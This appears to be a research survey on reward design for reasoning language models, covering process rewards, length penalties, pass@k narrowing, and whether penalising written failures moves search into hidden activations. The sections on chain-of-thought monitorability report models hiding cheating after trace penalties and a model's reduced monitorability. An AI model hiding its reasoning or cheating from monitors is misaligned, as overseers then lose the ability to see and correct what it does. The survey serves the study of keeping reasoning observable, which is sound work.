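Over many traces, the outcome reward can still discourage the dead end. If traces that open with 4 + 9 succeed 60% of the time and others succeed 80%, training makes that opening less likely. But if the model always recovers, both kinds of trace earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't discourage the opening.

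A length penalty gives the model a reason to avoid detours, because they make the trace longer. But the penalty lowers the score of the whole trace, so the useful steps lose credit too. It also penalises a detour as much as an equally long check of the final answer.

A process reward can penalise a step such as 4 + 9 = 13, which is correct arithmetic, because it leads to a dead end. *VersaPRM* (2025) instructs a language model to label such steps as bad and to report the earliest bad step. The labelling model is given the correct answer and a reference explanation, which the model that wrote the step did not have. By contrast, the human labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* could give a neutral label to a poor suggestion that was technically valid.

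### Labels that stop at the first error

Those labellers marked steps only up to the first incorrect one. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, this made the comparison with outcome labels simpler and limited the work, since judging a whole solution without an answer key means finding its first mistake.

The researchers used the labels to train a process verifier that chose among finished solutions. They did not use the verifier to train the model that wrote those solutions. The verifier scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the score is about 0.046. Later steps cannot raise the score above 0.05, even if they correct the mistake and reach the right answer.

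Later papers built the convention into their definitions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts an unfinished solution as wrong from its first error onwards. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) takes it as an axiom that a solution with an incorrect step has a wrong final answer. These definitions suit short solutions that never backtrack, but they don't allow for a solution that makes an error and then corrects it.

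Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how existing process verifiers judge traces that recover. They collected two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set contained no errors, and the other contained errors that the model had corrected along the way. The table shows how often each verifier judged the solutions correct:

| Verifier | No errors | Errors, later corrected |
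|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

If the last of these verifiers supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, it would reject nearly three-quarters of the correct traces that recover from an error. The model would then gain little reward from going back to fix a mistake.

Yang, He and colleagues replaced the convention with two rules. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as right. They had a language model apply these rules to 1.7 million examples and trained a verifier on the labels. When the verifier chose among 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best verifier. On AIME 2024, it only tied with the best of the others. *Inducing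 Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which a paragraph is wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong one.

A popular automatic method makes the opposite mistake. It judges a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking whether the continuations reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step can pass this test because the model corrects it later. The paper proposes not counting a success in the step's favour if the model reached it by revising that step.

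### One attempt against many

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's search even when nothing penalises failed branches. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128.

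The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one answer with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover for Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one method solves 90% of problems and another solves only the remaining 10%. A model that uses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@64 of almost 100%. If training leads it to use the first method 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 89%. But the chance that any of 64 attempts uses the second method is now less than 50%, so pass@64 falls to about 95%.

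*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this for an idealised model of training. If each method is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. The result depends on that assumption, because if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, a model can concentrate on it without loss.

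*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In the paper's experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

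They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain. A fall in pass@*k* therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that long training can widen the range of solvable problems in domains where the base model is weak and narrow it where the base model is strong.

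Models can also differ in variety without differing consistently in pass@*k*. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two methods moved three measures of variety in opposite directions, but neither version was consistently ahead on grade-school mathematics at 8 or 32 attempts.

### Training on wrong answers alone

It would be natural to blame penalties for this narrowing, but Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers narrowed the model much more than penalising wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. One version learned only from its correct answers and another only from its wrong ones. GRPO, a standard method that scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, learned from both. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks:

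| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Training on wrong answers alone produced nearly all of the improvement at one attempt and did not reduce performance at 256 attempts. In the last column, the gain over the base model amounts to only two of the 30 problems.

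Their explanation concerns where the probability goes after a penalty. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and it picks the first in an answer that is wrong. The update changes the raw scores behind these probabilities in the proportions −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Most of what the first token loses goes to the second, which was already the more likely alternative. When the model picks the first token in a correct answer, the signs reverse, and both alternatives lose ground even if one of them would also have worked.

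Penalising wrong answers can help a model that already has good alternatives, but it doesn't supply new ones. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on wrong answers alone didn't noticeably improve performance on logic tasks where the model started weak, and training on correct answers alone worked better.

Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. Every training signal was therefore negative, yet pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks. A related method that gives most weight to such problems raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Zhu and colleagues' compromise, which keeps a small reward for correct answers, did less well in Chen and colleagues' tests. Its pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 74.6%, compared with 78.5% for the base model.

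These experiments penalised wrong final answers, not failed branches. A trace that reached the right answer after five dead ends received no penalty, while a trace with a single mistake at the end was penalised on every token, including the good steps. Traces with wrong answers can contain many good steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned only on such traces improved substantially, although it scored 5% to 10% lower than one fine-tuned on traces with correct answers.

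The model in these experiments also could not give up for a reward of 0, because a blank answer counted as wrong. The worked model predicts abstention when trying is worth less than not trying, but it assumes that giving up earns 0.

### Penalties on length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalised only the length of correct answers. For an answer of length *L*, the reward is

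$$\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)\right).$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same problem, so a hard problem can have long answers without a heavier penalty. The function *σ* converts the relative length to a number between 0 and 1, and *α* sets the size of the penalty. Because *α* is below 1, even a very long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one, and the model never gets a higher reward by abstaining, however many dead ends it explores.

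They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With *α* = 0.1, its traces on the MATH benchmark shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With *α* = 0.2, traces on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. Traces shrank by a larger percentage on easy problems. Compared with the same training without a length penalty, *α* = 0.2 reduced tokens by 77% on grade-school problems and by 22% on AIME.

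Accuracy fell further with *α* = 0.4. Arora and Zanette suggest that the traces shortened too quickly for the model to adapt. At that setting, the model can also earn more reward by giving up some accuracy. Suppose one approach to a problem gives answers one standard deviation longer than the mean, and another gives answers one standard deviation shorter. The shorter approach earns more on average even if it is right up to 5% less often with *α* = 0.1, or up to 21% less often with *α* = 0.4.

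A small penalty can also become a large one by accident. Many training methods divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. If every attempt in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so the division cancels *α* and the pressure to be brief is the same whether *α* is 0.01 or 0.4. When Arora and Zanette divided rewards this way, length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

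*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the length penalty among the steps according to how much each contributes to the right answer. A step gets credit only if it raises the model's confidence in that answer above its previous peak. A failed branch that only rules something out may get no credit.

### Penalising the failed steps themselves

The experiment closest to penalising failed branches is in Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*. They divide a trace at words such as "however" and "wait". At each division they stop the reasoning, have the model answer several times, and record the share of correct answers. The reward for a step is the change in that share.

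Suppose the share is 40% at the start, drops to 10% when the model enters a bad branch, returns to 40% when it backs out, and then rises to 90%. The rewards for the three steps are −0.3, +0.3 and +0.5, which total 0.5, the same as for a trace that goes directly from 40% to 90%. The step that made success less likely is penalised, and backing out cancels the penalty. A fixed penalty for each failed branch, as in the worked model, would remain even after the model recovered.

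Many steps leave the share unchanged. For these, the method looks a few steps ahead and passes back a reduced part of the next large change. A failed branch that did no harm can therefore earn credit if a breakthrough soon follows.

Yue, Dong and colleagues applied the method to models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and report much shorter traces without a loss of accuracy. They had reason to expect shorter traces, because DeepSeek-R1, acting as judge, found significant ineffective steps in more than half of the answers that two of these models gave to 500 mathematics problems. But an ineffective step on an easy problem is often an unnecessary branch, and a model can cut such branches even if it still needs dead ends to solve hard problems.

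Penalising individual steps can also encourage empty ones. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a verifier gave each sentence +1 if it was faithful to a source text and −1 if not. Small reasoning models responded by writing sentences that were correct but added no information, so the researchers also had to penalise those.

The experiments differ in what lowers the reward, and only one directly penalises a step for making success less likely:

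| Study | What lowers the reward | Penalty on a failed branch in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A wrong final answer | None |
| Chen and colleagues | A wrong final answer, mainly on unsolved problems | None |
| Arora and Zanette | The length of a correct answer | Only for its length |
| *Beyond Token Length* | Too many steps, or a wrong answer | Only for the steps it adds |
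| *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Length, divided among steps by their contribution | For its length, depending on its contribution |
| Yue, Dong and colleagues | A step that makes a correct answer less likely | Yes, if the chance of success falls |

None of them applies a fixed penalty to every failed branch, so they don't test when a model should give up. A direct test would vary *λ*, keep the reward for a correct answer constant, and measure accuracy separately for problems that the model initially solves in 50%, 10% and 1% of its attempts.

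## Does penalising visible failures move the search out of sight?

Penalising visible failures might move the search out of sight if the search is short. Some networks that play chess and Sokoban look several moves ahead in their activations, and recent language models can solve fairly hard mathematics problems without writing anything before the answer. But a model can do only a limited amount of search internally, and no published study appears to have penalised ordinary failed branches and then looked for hidden search.

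Hidden search means comparing alternatives in a model's activations without writing them in its reasoning trace. The penalty model in the previous section implies that penalising each written failure creates an incentive for hidden search. This incentive does not show that a model is able to search this way.

### Three explanations for a clean trace

Suppose a model used to write several attempts at each problem but writes only one after training that penalises visible failures. The model may have stopped searching and simply act on its first guess. Training may have improved the first guess, as distillation does, so that the model no longer needs to search. Or the model may still compare several options in its activations.

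The trace looks the same in all three cases, but accuracy may differ. Take a medium problem, where each try has a 50% chance of success, and a hard one, where each try has a 10% chance. If the tries are independent and the model always recognises a correct answer, it solves these problems at the following rates:

| How the model works | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Writes up to ten tries | 99.9% | 65% |
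| Search lost, old first guess only | 50% | 10% |
| Hidden search with room for three tries | 88% | 27% |
| Hidden search with room for ten tries | 99.9% | 65% |
| Better first guess | Depends on the improvement | Depends on the improvement |

If accuracy on hard problems drops to the level of the old first guess, the search has been lost. If it stays higher, we can't tell why from accuracy alone. For example, if the old first guess was right 10% of the time, a score of 27% could come from three hidden tries at that rate, or from a first guess that has improved to 27%.

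Performance on unfamiliar problems can also help distinguish hidden search from better first guesses. First guesses improve most on problems that resemble the training problems, while a general search procedure should also work on new ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because better guessing can generalise too, and a hidden search may rely on heuristics that don't.

More direct evidence has to come from inside the model. If a model compares options, its activations should contain information about options it later rejects, and altering that information should change its choice.

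### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network works out later moves before it picks the first one. The network played in a single pass, without tree search.

In one puzzle, White wins by giving up a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

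Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. They then made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Finally, they ran Leela on the original position, replacing its activations for one square with those from the altered position.

The square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, the equivalent fall was only from 50% to about 37%.

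They also found a component that often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting the single number in it that links those two squares to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe trained on the network's activations identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

These results show that a network can learn to look ahead without a search program. They don't show how often it does so, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require it. The experiments also traced the winning line, which doesn't establish that the network compared that line with others.

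Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves, although this varies greatly from position to position. This is evidence that the network compares options. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override the results of the look-ahead.

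### A Sokoban network that abandons plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a bad push may make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its activations held a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute before committing.

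Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets as the beginnings of paths.
2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps.
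4. Another path can then grow in its place. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The third step is a form of backtracking. The network starts on a path and drops it because it is blocked, before making a move, so anyone watching the game would see only the path it took.

To check that the network uses these plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that represent paths. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels. They found the same kinds of structure in four other networks they trained separately.

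The Sokoban network is the clearest example here of a failed branch that exists only in activations. But it is a recurrent network, so it feeds its internal state back into itself. It runs its three layers three times for each move and carries the result to the next move, so it can extend or revise a plan for as long as the game allows. A standard language model can't feed its activations back to its first layer.

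### Taking the written steps away

Language models can learn to do some written work internally. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained models to write out every step of a calculation, then removed the steps a few at a time, training further after each removal, until the models gave the answer directly. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with high accuracy this way, but could not learn to do so from questions and answers alone.

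A penalty that slowly increases during training might have a similar effect on written failures. But multiplication follows a fixed procedure with no dead ends, so the result is evidence that training can move written work into the activations, not that it can move a search there.

Another approach lets the model reason in continuous vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. A standard model ends each pass by choosing a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Hao and colleagues in which the model skips this choice and feeds its final internal state back in as the next input.

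A model that reasons in writing must pick one option at a time, such as opening a Game of 24 problem with either 13 − 9 or 10 − 9. A vector can carry some information about both openings into the next pass. Hao and colleagues reported that their vectors could encode several possible next steps, which let the model explore branches side by side, much like a breadth-first search. Their method did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require much backtracking. The earlier finding that a model reasoning in its internal states was more accurate when it switched answers also fits this account.

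The design of these models makes hidden search easier. They show what a developer could build, but not how a penalty would affect a model that reasons in text.

### How much fits into one pass

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure, called opaque serial depth, of how much step-by-step computation a model can do out of sight. It is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. In a standard language model, the readable points are the tokens.

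The measure counts only operations that must happen in sequence. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on this depth. For the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the limit is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

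where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. For the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, it is 4,490. The operations are as simple as one multiplication, so thousands of them may amount to only a few steps of reasoning. A longer text hardly helps, because doubling *T* adds only 20 to the larger model's limit.

Writing out the steps helps because each new token starts another pass that can build on everything written so far, so a trace of 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to 1,000 passes. If the model writes unrelated text instead, later passes can still read the activations of earlier ones, but only from lower layers to higher ones. The number of layers then limits the length of the chain, however much text the model writes.

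A limit on depth restricts some searches more than others. The Game of 24 has 3,888 paths of only three moves each. A wide enough network could in principle check them all at once, with little depth and no backtracking. Such a hidden search would look quite different from a written one, which tries one branch after another.

A deep tree rules this out, because a binary tree of 30 levels has about a billion paths. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build a similar restriction into their definition. Without a limit on size, a network could avoid serial work by using a table that lists the answer to every possible input. They also point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some problems, including certain planning problems, have fast step-by-step solutions but no shallow ones.

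A model with enough depth to search may still not learn to use it. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs. With carefully chosen training examples, the models did learn to search. Each layer enlarged the set of points known to be reachable, so a few layers could cover long distances. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and neither making the models larger nor letting them write out the search solved the problem. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty was in learning to search, rather than in a lack of room to carry out the search.

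A penalty on written failures should therefore affect some problems more than others. A model may be able to choose between a few short branches in its activations instead of in writing. In a long proof, each attempt depends on the result of the last, so the model would have to keep writing its attempts, find a better first guess or fail.

### What models now solve without writing

Models have recently become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics. It estimated how long a problem takes a person at the point where the model, answering without written reasoning, is right only half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

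The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models. These included tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model can't move its reasoning into another part of its output.

An increase of more than eightfold in one generation is large, but it doesn't measure hidden search. A model can answer a 30-minute problem at once because it compares several approaches internally or because it recognises the right one immediately, and the test doesn't distinguish between these. How long a problem takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of branches it requires.

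Greater depth probably explains only part of the increase. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computational depth of the company's current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The paper also finds that depth has grown slowly in recent years in models with published designs. If Pachocki's figure is right, much of Astra's improvement must come from doing more with similar depth, or from knowing more.

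Long reasoning still shows up in the text. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task depends on within ordinary, unrelated writing. The limit on a single pass therefore still seems to matter in practice, although it has moved.

### Cheating and honest failure

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for stating bad intentions did not reliably remove the bad behaviour and made it harder to see. This result concerned cheating. A failed attempt in an honest search differs from cheating in a way that affects whether the result is a reason not to penalise anything in a reasoning trace, as people sometimes argue.

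A model can act on an intention without stating it, but writing out a failed branch is often part of the work itself. When a model writes 4 + 9 = 13 and then tries several ways to continue, it uses those lines to find out that the branch is a dead end. If it stops writing them, it has to get the same information elsewhere or do without it.

The incentive is similar in both cases. Training favours whatever still earns the main reward while avoiding the penalty, and hidden search would do that. But hiding a search is harder than leaving out a statement, which requires no extra computation, because the model has to fit the search into a limited number of layers.

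So the inference applies best when the search is short. When choosing between two or three simple options, the model may lose little by not writing them down, and a reader would then learn less about how it reached its answer. In a long search, the model is more likely to become less accurate or to keep writing out its options despite the penalty.

Hiding an honest dead end is also less serious than hiding an attempt to cheat. The reader loses some information about how hard the problem was and which alternatives the model considered. But a model that has learned to keep these comparisons out of the text might do the same with others, and none of the experiments described here tests whether this happens.

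### What the laboratories say in 2026

Developers have become more concerned about this since OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the reasoning trace what the model did. In ordinary conditions, this was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, and sometimes none. Its longer traces were mostly about as informative as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

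This differs from OpenAI's earlier findings. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not seem to make monitoring much harder. Another post was titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Astra has much more control over what its trace contains, and that control increased during reinforcement learning.

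OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to penalties on the trace. It is still investigating the cause, but is "fairly confident" that graders scoring the trace directly created no significant pressure. The increase in control accompanied an increase in what Astra can do without writing.

If OpenAI is right, traces can become less informative even when nobody penalises their contents. A grader that scores only final answers still changes the trace, because the reward applies to all the text in the trace. Keeping the trace from graders removes one training pressure to hide failures, but the model may still stop writing them down.

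In 2025, OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong direct pressure to reasoning traces. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes preserving the traces' usefulness for monitoring as "a core goal of the research program". According to the system card, OpenAI will not accept further losses of that usefulness beyond an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to check a model's alignment.

Astra's design has also caused concern. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that part of the model uses recurrent depth, which passes text through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Running a block of ten layers four times, for example, gives the depth of 40 layers. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. He expects monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to design.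 OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its trace.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about what other companies might do next. Looped designs can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so developers have a strong commercial reason to use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard.

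Such a standard could draw on proposals from researchers at other organisations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still follow a model's reasoning. They also argue that a trace is more likely to stay understandable if training pushes it mainly towards natural language, and that incentives against natural language are worse than incentives unrelated to it. These are the views of individual researchers, not a commitment by Google about how it trains its models.

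Sheffield and colleagues, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, want developers to report how deep a computation their models can do between stretches of ordinary text. A developer can calculate this before training begins. The measure excludes, by design, the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, including length penalties and direct training on the trace, so penalising every failed branch would not change it. It therefore shows how much room a model has for hidden search but can't show whether training has led the model to use it.

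### How to test for hidden search

The penalty experiments in the previous section measured accuracy and length, and the chess and Sokoban studies examined the internals of networks that nobody had penalised for writing failures. A direct test would penalise a network for writing failures and then examine its internals for signs of search.

Countdown, the arithmetic game from earlier sections, would be a suitable task because a program can search the whole tree and determine exactly which written steps lead to dead ends. The researchers could also vary the number of options at each choice separately from the number of steps in a solution, since a model might be able to do a wide, shallow search without writing it out, but not a deep one.

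They would start with a model that already searches in writing and train four copies of it:

| Training | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | Whether written failures decline without a penalty |
| The same reward, minus a fixed amount for each failed branch | The effect of penalising failure |
| The same reward, minus a penalty for length | Whether shorter traces alone have the same effect |
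| Practice on correct solutions with no failed branches | What better first guesses look like |

The researchers would compare the copies on problems of each width and depth, including types that were not in the training data. They would also test each copy without written reasoning. If the penalised copy improved more than the others on this second test, some of its work might have moved into its activations.

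The next step would be to look for rejected options. Just before a model writes 13 − 9, a probe could test whether its activations contain information about what would follow from 10 − 9. Finding such information would not be enough, because the word-problem model in an earlier section failed to correct its mistakes even though its activations often indicated them. The researchers would therefore have to alter the information, for example by replacing it with activations from a similar puzzle in which 10 − 9 does lead to a solution. If the model then switched to 10 − 9, it had probably been comparing the two options.

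The researchers would also need to run the same tests on the original model, because it may already compare some options internally. Only an increase in this internal comparison after the penalty would show that the search had moved. They would also need to try their methods on a model known to search in its activations, such as one that reasons in continuous vectors. Otherwise, a failure to find hidden search might only mean that their methods could not detect it.

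## When is a failed candidate too costly to try?

A candidate is not worth trying when the attempt risks more harm than success would be worth, especially if the harm can't be undone. The argument for letting a search fail has so far relied on being able to test a candidate and then discard it. For example, a player who tries 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24 loses a little time and still has the four original numbers.

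That assumption suits a search run in thought or simulation. In online search, the searcher learns what a move does only by making it. A driver without a map, for example, has to drive the wrong routes that a driver with a map could rule out before leaving.

### Real-time A*

A* can switch between distant parts of a search tree at no cost because it keeps them in memory, but a robot can only continue from where it stands. Korf, in *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1988), analysed a version of A* for this situation, called real-time A* or RTA*. It counts costs from the current state instead of from the start, and repeats three steps:

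1. For each neighbouring state, it adds the cost of going there to the estimated cost of reaching the goal from there.
2. It moves to the neighbour with the lowest total.
3. It records the second-lowest total for the state it has just left, as an estimate of the cost of going back and trying another way.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction X, one move from both A and B. The goal seems to be 3 moves beyond A and 8 moves beyond B. A leads only to C, which looks even closer to the goal but is a dead end. The robot compares totals of 4 and 9 moves, goes to A, and records 9, the total through B, for X. It continues to C, then has to walk back through A to X before taking B, a detour of four moves. With a map, the robot would have examined A and C in memory and gone straight to B.

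Korf proved that RTA* always reaches a goal if there are finitely many states, every move has a positive cost, and a goal is reachable from every state. The robot can't circle forever, because each lap raises the lowest estimate in the loop until a way out looks better. The guarantee fails if some moves are one-way, since the robot may enter a region from which it can't reach the goal.

Simulated moves can replace some real moves. On the Eight Puzzle, a search that looked ten moves ahead generated 92 states per move on average and found solutions of 42 moves, twice the optimum. On the larger Fifteen Puzzle, finding solutions twice the optimal length required looking 22 moves ahead and examining 2,622 states per move.

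RTA*'s records suit the trip in progress, but they can be too high for a later trip. Learning real-time A*, or LRTA*, records the lowest total instead. If the first estimates are never too high, and starting points and tie-breaking are random, its values converge over repeated trips to the exact costs along every optimal path. The agent has to make many imperfect trips to learn these costs.

Those trips can be slow. At the junction above, LRTA* walks to C and back three times before the estimate for A rises enough to make B look better. This wastes twelve moves, even if LRTA* breaks ties in favour of leaving. *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2014) calls a region like this a heuristic depression, because its estimates are too low compared with those at its border.

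Some later algorithms move the agent back to its previous state whenever they raise an estimate, so that it can choose differently there. Bulitko and Bulitko (2018), in *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search*, point out that these backward moves add to the agent's travel just as forward moves do. An algorithm can avoid the extra travel by revising the earlier estimate in memory, but then the agent doesn't get another choice at that state.

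### Two identical doors

The competitive ratio measures how much an online searcher loses by not having a map. It divides the cost of the searcher's path by the cost of the best path. Suppose a junction has *k* corridors of length *L*, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the worst case, the searcher walks every wrong corridor in both directions first, so the ratio is

$$\frac{2(k-1)L + L}{L} = 2k-1.$$

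That is 3 for two corridors and 19 for ten. The searcher's loss is limited because it can always walk back.

Suppose a building has two identical doors, one leading to the goal and the other to a pit with no way out. In a second building, the doors are the other way round. The buildings look the same to the searcher, so a searcher following any fixed rule picks the same door in both and falls into the pit in one of them. It never reaches the goal there, so no finite ratio can hold for both buildings.

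According to the textbook assigned in Weinman's *Online Search*, no algorithm can avoid dead ends in all state spaces. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the searcher can't see any difference between the two buildings. Tossing a coin gives a 50% chance of survival in either building, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten such pairs of doors. A searcher that refuses to choose is safe but never reaches the goal.

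*Multidimensional online robot motion* proves that when a spherical robot must find its way through an unknown space of three or more dimensions, every online algorithm can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best path. If the designers can assume a fixed amount of clearance around the robot, an algorithm can guarantee a limit on how much worse its path is than the best one.

A searcher facing two identical doors, one of which leads to a pit, gets only one attempt in the real world. With a simulation of the building, it could try both doors there, fall into the simulated pit at most once, and then walk through the right door in the real building.

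### Learning without fatal mistakes

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when an agent learns by acting in the world. Researchers in safe exploration study how it can learn without doing irreparable damage. Theorists often avoid the question by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, paraphrase this assumption as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They add that it rarely holds in practice, since a robot helicopter, for example, can't recover on its own after a crash.

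They define safety as the ability to return home. If someone recalls the agent at a time *T*, when it is in state *S*<sub>*T*</sub>, a policy is safe at level *δ* if the agent has a return plan for which

$$\Pr(\text{the agent gets home from } S_T) \ge \delta.$$

The agent must have a single plan that works with this probability across all the maps it considers possible. In one of the paper's examples, two maps are equally likely and both have a way back, but it starts with a different move on each, so the agent is certain that a way back exists but doesn't know which move to make.

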